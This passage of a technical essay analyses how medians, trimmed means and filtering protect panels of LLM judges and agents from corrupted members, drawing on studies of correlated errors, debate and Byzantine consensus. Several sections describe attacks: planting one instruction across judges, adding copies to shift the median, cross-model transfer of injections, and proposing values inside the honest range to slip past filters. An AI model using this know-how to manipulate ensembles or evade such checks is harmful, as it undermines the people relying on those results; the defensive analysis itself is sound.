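| Inverted | top of the scale minus the true score | within 0.3 points RMSE |
| Random extremes | 0 or the top score, at random for each attribute | better at every rate from 10% |
| Far outliers | true score plus 10, plus very heavy-tailed noise | better by a factor of 10 to 1,000 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. A program finds it by starting from the mean, then repeatedly averaging the scores, with each judge weighted by one over its distance from the current answer, until the answer settles. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. If at least 70% of the judges lie within a distance r of the truth, it lies within 1.11r of the truth wherever the others are, and with 60% it lies within 1.34r. The simpler coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary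 median of each attribute separately. According to *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015), it achieves the best possible rate on clean normal data but is inferior to Tukey's median, another many-dimensional version of the median, when some data are corrupted. Acharya and colleagues set Tukey's median aside because it is very hard to compute, though they credit it with a breakdown point of one half in any dimension. A formula quoted in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) contradicts that breakdown point. In two or more dimensions, it gives the largest shift of Tukey's median as the normal quantile of (1 + e)/(2(1 − e)), where e is the corrupted fraction. The shift is 0.67σ at 20% corruption and infinite at one third.

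When no corruption was injected, the geometric median's RMSE was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's, and 0.9% higher in the middle case. This agrees with the small penalties for three correlated judges in the previous section.

With 30% of scores corrupted by random extremes, one panel of three judges scored 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% better than the roughly 1.45 it scored with the mean. Acharya and colleagues also stress that this panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, beat a single model with 675 billion, which scored 1.55. But they had corrupted 30% of the large model's scores too, and it had no other judges to offset the errors, so the fair comparison is between the median and the mean on the same three judges.

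The near-tie under zeros and inverted scores does not show that the choice of rule made no difference, because a gap of 0.3 points is about as large as the 0.27 points behind the 19% gain. The paper describes the gap once as always favouring the geometric median and once as up to 0.3 points in either direction. It attributes the near-tie to these corruptions leaving the mean roughly unchanged, but a score of zero lowers the average of any panel that should have given a positive score. The better explanation is that three judges are too few.

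### Two corrupted judges out of three

In a panel of three, two corrupted reports on the same side are enough to corrupt the median. If each judge fails independently with probability r, at least two of the three fail with probability 3r² − 2r³. The table gives the probability of a corrupted majority for panels of three and for larger panels.

| Chance that each judge fails | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 7 |
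|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

At a corrupted share of 30%, more than a fifth of panels of three have a corrupted majority, even though 30% is well below the breakdown point of one half. This is possible because the breakdown point applies to the share of corrupted reports on one question, while r is an average over many questions. Acharya and colleagues found that their judges' errors tend to coincide. If failures coincide in the same way, corrupted majorities are more common than the table shows.

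When corrupted judges all give the same score and outnumber the honest ones, the median has a larger error than the mean. Suppose there are three judges, the true score is 3, honest judges give exactly 3, and corrupted judges give 0. With two corrupted judges, the median is 0 and the mean is 1. With one, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. At a 10% failure rate, the RMSE is 0.50 for the median and 0.60 for the mean, but at 30% it is 1.39 for the median and 1.20 for the mean. The two are equal at a failure rate of 1/6, whatever the true score. With five judges they are equal at about 24%, and this rate approaches 50% as the panel grows.

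This calculation also applies to inverted scores, because two judges that invert the same true score agree with each other. But two corrupted judges that give random extremes choose the same extremes on all five attributes only once in 32 times, so they usually pull in different directions and the geometric median stays nearer the honest judge. The 19% gain therefore depends on corrupted judges disagreeing. An attacker who planted the same instruction in the input of two judges would probably make them agree.

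### The largest ratio

With far outliers on HelpSteer 2 at a corruption rate of 40%, neither the mean nor the geometric median gave useful estimates. The geometric median's RMSE was about 540 times smaller than the mean's (about 9.2 against 4,951), but the scale only runs from 0 to 4, and a panel that gave every answer a 2 would never be wrong by more than 2 points. At that rate, 35% of the panels have at least two corrupted judges, and the geometric median can then land far outside the scale.

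The experiment is better evidence for checking the range of the reports than for using a median, because clipping every report to the scale would remove most of the problem before aggregation. The scale is already part of a grading program, so clipping needs no extra information. For one attribute with a true score of 3, honest judges that are exactly right and 40% corruption, the clipped reports would give an RMSE of about 0.6 for both the mean and the ordinary median. With a true score of 1, the corrupted reports would be further from the true score after clipping, and the RMSE would be 1.2 for the mean and 1.4 for the median. The scores that the 13 judges returned on HelpSteer 2 ranged from −1 to 4, and none resembled the injected outliers.

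### Noise instead of bias

Acharya and colleagues also ran a control with imprecise but unbiased replacement scores. Each was the true score plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. All three rules became more accurate as the share of these replacements rose, which means that the replacements were closer to the reference scores than the judges' own scores had been. The mean did slightly better than both medians. The control confirms that the geometric median's advantage depends on corruption that pushes scores in a particular direction, as expected from the comparison of variances under normal errors.

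### Failures that nobody provoked

All the corruption in these experiments was artificial, but judges also failed without it. The most visible failure was an answer that the parser could not read and scored as zero. This happened in 0.59% of cases on HelpSteer 2, 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and never on UltraFeedback. The smallest judge, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3 prompts, so one weak judge can account for a large share of a panel's failures.

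At these average rates, a corrupted majority is rare. If failures are independent, two of three judges fail together about once in 9,600 answers at a failure rate of 0.59%, and once in 300 at 3.38%. The effect on the mean is also small. For a panel with a typical error of one point and a true score of 3, recording failures as zeros at a rate of 0.59% would raise the mean's RMSE by about 0.9%, the same as the middle estimate of the increase from switching to the geometric median. For reliable judges, natural parser failures are therefore no strong reason to choose either rule.

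A simpler remedy is to leave out the missing score or ask the judge again instead of recording a zero, since a program can detect when parsing fails. Acharya and colleagues left such scores out of their uncorrupted runs and replaced them with injected corruption in the other runs. They therefore did not test any rule on natural failures, and they call such a test the most important next step.

Persistent biases also arise naturally, and they are harder to detect because the scores look normal. On UltraFeedback, Claude models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points too low, while several smaller open models scored the attributes too high by similar amounts. These biases were measured against GPT-4's scores, so some may be GPT-4's own. Acharya and colleagues argue that the geometric median is robust to biases in mixed directions, but the mean can handle them better because opposite biases partly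 cancel. If three judges have biases of −0.6, +0.6 and +0.6, the mean is 0.2 too high, while the median has the majority's bias and is 0.6 too high.

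## The assumption that most agents are sound

Every guarantee for the median assumes that fewer than half of the reports on a question are bad. An average failure rate below one half doesn't ensure this, as the panels of three showed. How often at least half of the reports are bad depends largely on whether the agents tend to fail on the same questions.

### Nine agents and one cause

Suppose each of nine agents gives a bad report on 10% of questions. If they fail independently, the chance that at least five reports on a question are bad is

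126(0.1)⁵(0.9)⁴ + 84(0.1)⁶(0.9)³ + … = 0.00089

If nine agents each fail independently on 10% of questions, a majority of them fail on about 0.09% of questions, or one in 1,100. If all nine always fail together, a majority fail on 10% of questions, which is about 112 times as often, even though each agent is just as reliable.

Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several components meant to back one another up. The problem arose in software long before language models. *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed, runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote. As *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts, Avizienis showed that the chance of a majority failure falls exponentially with the number of programs if their failures are independent and rare. An experiment by Knight and Leveson then found that separately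 written programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. Later work traced some common failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification that all the programmers had received. Gaps and ambiguities in a shared prompt can likewise make agents fail together.

Most ensembles lie between full independence and complete dependence, and two simple models describe these cases. In the *common-cause model*, all nine agents fail together on a share c of questions, and on the rest each fails independently with probability q. In the *beta-binomial model*, every question has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), and the agents fail independently given that probability. Questions then range from easy to treacherous. Let p be each agent's overall failure rate and ρ the correlation between two agents'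 failures. The common-cause model has

c = ρp/(1 − p + ρp) and q = p(1 − ρ)

The two parameters of the beta distribution add up to 1/ρ − 1, and the first parameter is p times that sum. With p = 0.1, the chance of a bad majority among nine agents is as follows.

| Correlation between two agents' failures | Common-cause model | Beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
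| 0.4 | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| 0.7 | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between agents' failures makes a bad majority 13 to 19 times as likely as it would be if they failed independently. The common-cause and beta-binomial models also give different results from each other, even with identical failure rates and correlations, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a large group fails together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this point about agents that vote on changes to a computer system. Which model gives the worse result also varies. At a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of agents would have a bad majority on 1.1% of questions in the common-cause model but on only 0.3% in the beta-binomial model, where extra agents help on every question whose failure probability is below one half.

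The 1.1% is a lower bound. He and Yu prove that if some event makes every copy of a model approve the same invalid change, and there are enough copies to pass it, adding more copies cannot reduce the chance of a wrong approval below the probability of that event. They list possible common causes, including shared model weights, training data, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and evidence. Their own protocol gives every agent the same package of evidence so that all vote on the same thing, which means a misleading package reaches all of them.

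A bad majority of numerical reports spoils the median only if the errors fall mostly on one side. If five of nine reports are bad, three too high and two too low, the median is still one of the four sound reports. Errors from independent malfunctions may balance, but a common cause usually pushes the bad reports in the same direction.

### Measured panels

Panels of real models often err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority label of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and all nine wrong on fewer than one. But all nine were right on 290 items and all nine wrong on 51.

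The nine model judges were unanimous on 319 items, and on 29 of them (9.1%) they agreed on the wrong label. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, while simulated judges with the same error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%.

Shared difficulty explains some of this, since ambiguous sentences mislead everyone. Kohli adjusted for it by grouping items according to how much the 100 people disagreed, but the adjustment explained only 6.8% of the gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. People's disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard, so the true share could be larger. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 votes. The judges also tended to err in the same direction. On items that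 all nine got wrong, 51% of the confusions were wrong answers of "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. Rewording the prompt left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94.

### What a guarantee is worth for three judges

Acharya and colleagues measured joint accuracy on panels of judges that score text. They counted a judge as accurate on an answer if its scores lay within a set distance of the reference scores. Across three distances and two sets of answers, the correlation between two judges' accuracy was 0.45 to 0.53, so three judges were equivalent to 1.45 to 1.58 independent ones.

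They also report that raw scores correlate at 0.49 on both HelpSteer sets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, and use these figures to argue that adding judges beyond three helps little. Raw scores are the wrong input for that argument because they can correlate even when judges share no errors. Two judges that were always right would have a correlation of 1, because both would follow the quality of the answers. The correlation between whether each judge is accurate doesn't have this problem.

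Their theory includes a guarantee for correlated panels. It states that the geometric median lies within a fixed distance of the truth with probability at least

1 − 1/(β²N_eff)

Here β is the share of judges, beyond the corrupted share α, that the proof allows to be inaccurate. Since α + β must stay below one half, β² is below 1/4, and the formula gives a positive probability only if N_eff exceeds 4. Three judges are too few even if they are fully independent. At a correlation of 0.45 or more, no number of judges is enough, because N_eff never passes 2.2. With N_eff = 1.5, the guaranteed probability is below −1.6, so the bound is uninformative.

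Acharya and colleagues call the guarantee non-trivial in one passage and concede in another that it breaks down for their three-judge panels. They suggest it would work for ten to thirty judges with a correlation of 0.2 and β = 0.2, but it fails there too, because β = 0.2 requires an N_eff above 25 and a correlation of 0.2 limits N_eff to 5. Their guarantee for independent judges, 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), is positive but weak, giving a probability of at least about 6% for three judges and β = 0.2.

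A panel can perform well even when its guarantee is weak, and the measured correlation allows a more direct estimate of its performance. On HelpSteer 2, about 70% of individual judgements fell within the middle of the three distances, and the correlation there was 0.53. Three independent judges would include at least two accurate ones 78% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model with the measured correlation, the figure is 71%, barely above the 70% for one judge. The median of three protects against a single inaccurate judge, but when one judge in these panels was inaccurate, at least one other usually was too.

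### When one model holds most of the seats

Most agents in an ensemble can be wrong even when they are honest and nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a builder runs nine agents, five on one model and four on four other models. The five agents that share a model report 160, and the others all report 100. The median is 160 and the mean is 133. If the true value is 100, the median has nearly twice the error of the mean, because the five agents make the same mistake and form a majority. Using only one report per model gives 160, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the median is then 100.

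If the true value is 160, however, the same change makes the result worse. The case for *one seat per base model* depends on how much evidence the copies add. At the correlations that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured on Fermi questions, five copies of one model are equivalent to 1.08 independent agents, and four different models are equivalent to 1.44. The evidence therefore favours 100, but much less strongly than a count of four models against one would suggest.

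Dropping the extra copies loses little precision, since by the same measure four of the five together add only 0.08 of an agent. A builder can keep that small gain by taking the median of each model's reports and then the median of those medians. This also removes one-off slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, before the models are compared.

A larger drawback of the rule is that it gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. Kohli found that the best single judge beat a majority vote of nine on three of four tasks, for example by 84.2% to 77.7% on one set of sentence pairs, and was 0.2 points behind on the other. The best judge's advantage is somewhat overstated because it was chosen after the answers were known, but the Fermi study also found that no mixture of models was significantly better than five copies of the most accurate one. A builder who has questions with known answers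 and a clearly superior model may lose accuracy by including every model.

Using one report per model can also reduce protection against agents that fail separately. If one model runs five agents and four other models run one each, an attacker must corrupt five agents to control the median of all nine reports. With one report per model, corrupting three of the four single-agent models is enough. The rule suits ensembles in which all copies of a model fail together, because corrupting the model with five copies no longer decides the result.

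### Different names, one origin

Dividing seats by model name protects the median only if the names refer to different models. Developers fine-tune one another's published models and *distil* them, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. In the example, if two of the four other models were fine-tuned from the first and inherited its mistake, the five estimates would be 160, 160, 160, 100 and 100, and the median would return to 160.

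For this reason, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that models write and test, calls vendor names weak evidence of independence. It recommends measuring the correlation of failures, and doing so again whenever a model is updated. This requires questions with known answers, because only agreement on wrong answers points to a shared origin or weakness.

Several measurements support this caution. When Kohli reduced his panel to the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Having two fewer judges would alone have lowered it only to about 2.09. The rest of the fall came from a higher correlation, which he attributes to the best judges erring on the same hard items. The three pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of judges from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight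 judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Mixing models still reduces joint failure. Nogueira, Pattabiraman, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested solutions from twelve models to 224 programming problems. Ensembles of three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. A failed test is a cruder measure than the size of a numerical error, but the pattern matches the Fermi study, where mixing models helped more than adding copies but left much of the error.

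### Adding copies to move the median

So far the builder has decided how many agents take part. If outside parties can enter agents, any of them can move the median by entering extra copies, without changing another agent's report. The seven reports from the first section were 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 1000, with a median of 105. If whoever runs the last agent adds two copies that also report 1000, the median rises to 110. Four extra copies raise it to 120, and six raise it to 1000. Each pair of copies moves the median one place up the sorted list.

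Economists call this a false-name manipulation. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives an example in which three participants want the outcome to be as close as possible to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The median is 2. If the participant who prefers 1 enters under two extra identities, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the median is 1. The median is strategyproof when each participant has one report, but not when a participant can report under several identities.

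Todo and colleagues define a rule as *false-name-proof* if no participant can gain by using several identities, whatever the others report. They consider rules that treat all identities alike and always return a value between the lowest and highest reports, and prove that the false-name-proof ones are exactly those that work as follows. Each rule has a fixed number α, chosen in advance. It returns α if α lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise returns the report nearest to α. Repeating a report doesn't change the result, because the result depends only on α and the lowest and highest reports.

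That protection removes nearly all the benefit of aggregation, because the rules that provide it don't average out errors. With α = 100, the rule returns 100 for the seven reports, and it would still return 100 if the five middle reports were all 119. The rule returns the lowest report if α is below every possible report, and the highest if α is above every possible report.

A builder who wants to keep the median therefore has to control who takes part. Todo and colleagues mention verifying identities and charging for participation, which make extra copies harder or more expensive to enter. Accepting only one report per base model also stops identical copies from adding influence, as long as the builder can tell which model produced each report. Someone could defeat a check based on names alone by entering five lightly altered versions of one model under five names.

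### How often one manipulation reaches several models

An attacker doesn't need to add copies of an agent to the ensemble if one planted instruction works on the agents already in it. Published success rates vary widely, and they concern jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents that browse the web, so the rate for numerical estimates could be higher or lower.

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), manipulations that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average, and against Claude Sonnet 3.7 90% of the time. Many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. A strong model may therefore remain sound while most of the others fail, and a median that counts each model once would then follow the failing models. In *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreaks, the most transferable attack succeeded on other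 models about 43% of the time on average. The 82.5% figure is probably higher partly because it covers only manipulations that had already succeeded against a strong model.

Public competitions also suggest that attacks transfer between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that models from the same family or developer have similar patterns of vulnerability, which is a reason to count related models together when assigning seats. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) warns that competitions may overstate transfer, because entrants who succeeded against one model could adapt the same approach to others. Someone who deliberately targets an ensemble could do the same, so the higher transfer rates may be more relevant to that threat.

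Using different models gives only partial protection against an altered document if every agent reads it. The builder can also give agents different sources, so that one altered document reaches a minority of them. This works only if the sources are independent. Several news stories, for example, may all repeat one agency report.

### Close agreement protects a wrong answer

Agents that share most of their errors also agree closely, so a corrupted minority cannot move the median far. In the Fermi study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the typical interquartile range of estimates within a team of five copies was 0.21 OOM. If honest reports are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.2 OOM, two corrupted agents in a team of five can raise the median by 0.17 OOM on average, or roughly 50%.

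The error shared by the whole team had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude (OOM) across questions, a factor of more than 400. Some extreme questions inflate that figure, but even the median error was 1.86 OOM, a factor of about 70. Because the agents' estimates were close together, an attacker who controlled two of the five would typically change the result far less than the model's own error already had. A corrupted agent that reported a value far from the others would also be easy to spot, although the others might be no nearer the truth.

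Mixing models weakens this protection. At the correlations given earlier, 0.906 between agents using the same model and 0.591 between agents using different models, variation within a team rises from about 9% of the total error variance to 41%. A mixed team's reports therefore spread about twice as widely, and a corrupted minority of the same size can move the median about twice as far. Using a different model for each agent does, however, make it less likely that most agents fail together.

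## Agents that see one another's estimates before reporting

The median's guarantees assume that the honest reports are fixed. Many systems let agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the final aggregation, a procedure that developers call debate. A corrupted agent can then affect the aggregate both through its own report and by influencing the honest agents' revisions. The median still lies within the range of the honest reports, but the corrupted agent may have shifted that range.

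### One corrupted agent over two rounds

Suppose four honest agents estimate 90, 95, 105 and 120, and a fifth, corrupted agent reports 1000. The median is 105, and it would stay between 95 and 105 whatever the fifth agent reported. Now suppose the agents see all five numbers before reporting, and each honest agent moves a fifth of the way from its own estimate towards the average of the other four. For the agent at 90, that average is 330, so it moves up by 48.

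| Agent | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90 | 138.0 |
| Honest | 95 | 141.8 |
| Honest | 105 | 149.3 |
| Honest | 120 | 160.5 |
| Corrupted | 1000 | 1000 |
| Median of all five | 105 | 149.3 |

Every honest report in the second round is higher than any honest report in the first. Removing the corrupted agent before the final aggregation would hardly help, because the median of the other four is 145.5. If the corrupted agent keeps reporting 1000, the honest agents' average moves 5% of the remaining distance toward 1000 in each round, and it is more than halfway there after 14 rounds.

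The median fails here because each honest agent averages the estimates it reads, and one extreme report can shift an average by any amount. Discussion adds an aggregation step inside every agent, and the builder doesn't choose the rule for that step. Language models also read arguments, so a corrupted agent that reports 300 and claims the others forgot a factor of three could move honest agents further than one that reports 1000 without an argument.

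### What discussion does among sound agents

Fortuna and Bertalanič let the teams in their Fermi study revise their estimates twice, with each agent seeing its teammates' answers. In homogeneous teams of five, the typical spread of the estimates fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude (OOM). By the third round, for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave the same number on half or more of the questions. The standard deviation of the shared error across questions stayed at 2.64 OOM before and after the revisions.

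The debate improved accuracy only slightly. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for a single agent, 2.251 for the geometric mean of five initial answers, and 2.233 for the geometric mean after the debate. Averaging the initial answers reduced the error by 1.3%, and the debate reduced it by a further 0.8% but tripled the number of model calls. The debate improved accuracy for eight models and worsened it for four.

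A second experiment separated the effect of seeing teammates' answers from the effect of revising. Some agents revised after seeing only their own previous answer. Their teams' error fell by 0.029 OOM, compared with 0.021 for teams whose members saw one another's answers. The difference was not significant for the geometric mean, but it was significant for the median, in favour of revising alone. Spread fell from 0.221 to 0.048 OOM among agents that saw their teammates' answers and rose to 0.427 among those that didn't. Reading other answers therefore produced the agreement, and revising produced the small gain in accuracy. Agents that saw their teammates' answers converged even though they were told in the prompt that consensus was not the goal and that they should change a number only to fix a concrete mistake.

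This convergence can make the last round look safer than it is. In the first round, two corrupted agents out of five could raise the median by roughly 50%. By the same calculation, two agents that first misbehave in the third round could raise it by only about 3%. But an agent corrupted from the start may have influenced the number the others converged on.

A software defect weakens the study's results for mixed teams. In teams drawn from five models, error rose by 0.088 OOM between the first and third rounds (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.164). The program that passed answers between agents misread some numbers written in the form a × 10^b. In 32.6% of the mixed teams and 22.5% of the homogeneous ones, an agent saw a different number from the one its teammate had written. Excluding the affected teams reduced the rise in mixed teams to 0.012 OOM (−0.065 to 0.092) but hardly changed the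 homogeneous results on the main question set. Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about debate in mixed teams.

The defect accidentally corrupted some estimates, and a larger rise in error would be expected if the misread numbers misled the agents that saw them. This is not a clean test, because answers in scientific notation may belong to harder questions. The researchers also showed some mixed teams answers to unrelated questions, and these teams' error rose by 0.187 OOM, or about 8%. When mixed teams revised without seeing teammates' answers, error rose by 0.057 OOM, which was not significant. These runs used the same faulty software, but they are the study's most direct sign that bad numbers from teammates change honest reports.

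Discussion between different models may still help when all of them are sound. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, asked groups of three models for forecasts on 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They compared the median of the three independent forecasts with the median after each model had read all three forecasts and their reasoning. They scored forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693.

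| Group and information | Median before discussion | Median after discussion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| The same three models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

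The mixed groups improved by about 4%, which amounts to roughly 2% more probability on the actual outcome. Groups made up of copies of one model did not improve, as in the Fermi study. The one significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. None of the groups contained a corrupted agent.

### Failure to agree and agreement on a bad value

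Some systems have no central program to take a median, so the agents must settle on a number among themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether they can. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sent the others a number and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a valid agreement if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

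The agents often failed even when none of them was corrupted. The table gives the results of 600 such runs with two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.

| Runs without corrupted agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible corrupted agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |

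If the researchers ran every group size equally often, these figures imply a success rate of about 45% for groups of 8. The warning alone lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, even though every agent was honest.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four corrupted agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. They report that a single corrupted agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. Nearly all the failures were timeouts. Regardless of the number of corrupted agents, few runs stopped without a valid agreement, a category that includes any that settled on a bad value.

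That finding is weak evidence that corrupted agents cannot steer a group. They were instructed to prevent agreement, so they had no reason to push the others towards a particular number. An agreement also counts as valid if it matches any honest agent's starting number, and the starting numbers of eight agents span 39 of the 50 points on average. A corrupted agent could therefore talk the group into the most extreme starting number held by an honest agent, and the run would count as a success. The game has no true value, so the experiment measures only whether agents agree, not how good their estimate is.

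A builder who can collect the reports centrally can avoid the timeouts by taking their median, which always gives a number even when the agents would fail to agree on one.

### Dropping extreme values before each update

Control engineers use a trimmed mean in one standard method for helping networks of simple devices agree when some are faulty, called weighted mean-subsequence-reduced updating (W-MSR). *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes how each agent discards the F largest and F smallest values it receives from its neighbours (the agents that send it messages), then moves to a weighted average of the remaining values and its own. F is the largest number of corrupted neighbours that the builder expects any agent to have.

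With F = 1 and equal weights, the honest agent at 90 in the earlier example receives 95, 105, 120 and 1000. It drops 95 and 1000, then averages 90, 105 and 120 to get 105. The other three honest agents each get 106.7, so the second-round median is 106.7 instead of 149.3.

The honest agents' estimates always stay within the range of their first estimates. Suppose a corrupted value survived the trimming and was higher than every honest neighbour's value. The F values trimmed from the top would be at least as high, so they would be corrupted too, making F + 1 corrupted neighbours when at most F are assumed. The same argument applies at the bottom, so every surviving value lies within the honest range, and so does their average. Corrupted agents can still shift the result within that range. Here, trimming removes only the 1000 at the top and an honest value at the bottom, so the honest agents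 settle above their original average of 102.5.

Whether the agents also converge depends on which agents exchange estimates. For example, eight honest agents might form two groups of four, with each agent connected to its three groupmates and to one partner in the other group. Everyone in one group estimates 100, and everyone in the other estimates 200. With F = 1, each agent in the first group receives 100, 100, 100 and 200, drops the 200 and one 100, and stays at 100. The second group stays at 200 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.

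The condition that prevents this is called *r-robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside it. W-MSR converges if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. Of an agent's 2F + 1 outside neighbours, F may be corrupted and the trimming may remove F honest ones, which leaves one honest value to move the agent's estimate away from its group's. In the example, each agent has only one outside neighbour, but with F = 1 at least one agent needs three. Having many connections is not enough, and *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) states that for every F, there is a 2F-robust network whose agents fail to agree.

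When all N agents see one another, the network is ⌈N/2⌉-robust, so the condition requires five agents to tolerate one corrupted agent and nine to tolerate two. Other procedures can tolerate B corrupted agents with somewhat fewer agents in total, but none can guarantee agreement unless N is at least 3B + 1, because a corrupted agent can send different numbers to different recipients. If a central program instead collects one report from each of nine agents, the median stays within the range of the honest reports even if four agents are corrupted.

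### Trimming applied to language models

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried this kind of trimming on agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, alongside corrupted agents instructed to pull some of them high and others low. Before each round, a filter removed the B highest and B lowest proposals. The language model then read the remaining proposals and chose its own next number, whereas W-MSR would have computed an average. Each cell in the table gives the share of ten runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number.

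| Temperature | No filter: 0 / 2 / 4 corrupted | Filter: 2 / 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% / 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% / 10% / 30% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 90% |

The condition N ≥ 3B + 1 holds for up to seven corrupted agents, so agreement was possible in every cell. The unfiltered agents often failed to reach it, and in a separate test, giving them more rounds did not reliably help. With ten runs per cell, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, but the gap to the unfiltered runs is large.

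The attack was easy to filter because the corrupted agents aimed for the ends of the scale, which trimming removes, and did not know that a filter existed. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. The game scored only agreement, so even a perfect result doesn't show that the agents settled on a sensible number. On a sparser network, where the theory guarantees agreement with up to four corrupted agents, the unfiltered agents already agreed most of the time and the filter added little.

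Another of their tests suggests why filtering worked so well. When the filter removed six proposals from each end, the agents agreed in all ten runs, whether there were zero, two or four corrupted agents. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. With no corrupted agents, removing six from each end of about fifteen proposals leaves only the middle two or three, so every agent sees roughly the group's median and has little else to choose. A builder who can filter proposals for each agent in each round could instead take the median of the first proposals and skip the later rounds.

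### Filtering by judged quality

Trimming requires answers that can be put in order. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to answers of any kind by having agents score them. In every round, each agent rates its own answer and its neighbours' from 0 to 1, drops up to F of the neighbours' answers it rated below its own, starting with the lowest, and writes a new answer after reading the rest. Because agents drop only low-rated answers, the network only needs to be (F + 1)-robust. This ensures that every agent keeps at least one neighbour and that the dropped messages don't split the network into isolated parts.

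One test used problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest. Four honest agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and three corrupted agents sent answers that a weaker model had given to unrelated questions. After six rounds, the honest agents' accuracy had fallen from 100% to 93%. It fell to 10% under an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, because the corrupted agents claimed full confidence.

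Filtering worked far better than trusting self-reported confidence, but a vote before any discussion would have done better still, scoring 100%, because the four honest agents, a majority of the seven, already had every answer right. On another contest, AIME 2025, the stronger agents' scores fell from 74–78% to 67–70% after discussion, while the weaker honest agents improved. Lee and colleagues note that their filter depends on the agents' ability to judge answers, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. They tested only one form of attack, and its off-topic answers were probably easy to recognise.

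### Collecting reports before any discussion

The simplest defence is to aggregate reports that agents submit before seeing anyone else's. One corrupted agent then controls only one report, so the limits on how far a minority can move the median apply in full. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, build DecentLLMs on this principle, for settings with no trusted central program. Worker agents answer a question in parallel without communicating. Evaluator agents then independently score every answer on five criteria, and the geometric median of their scores determines which answer is selected.

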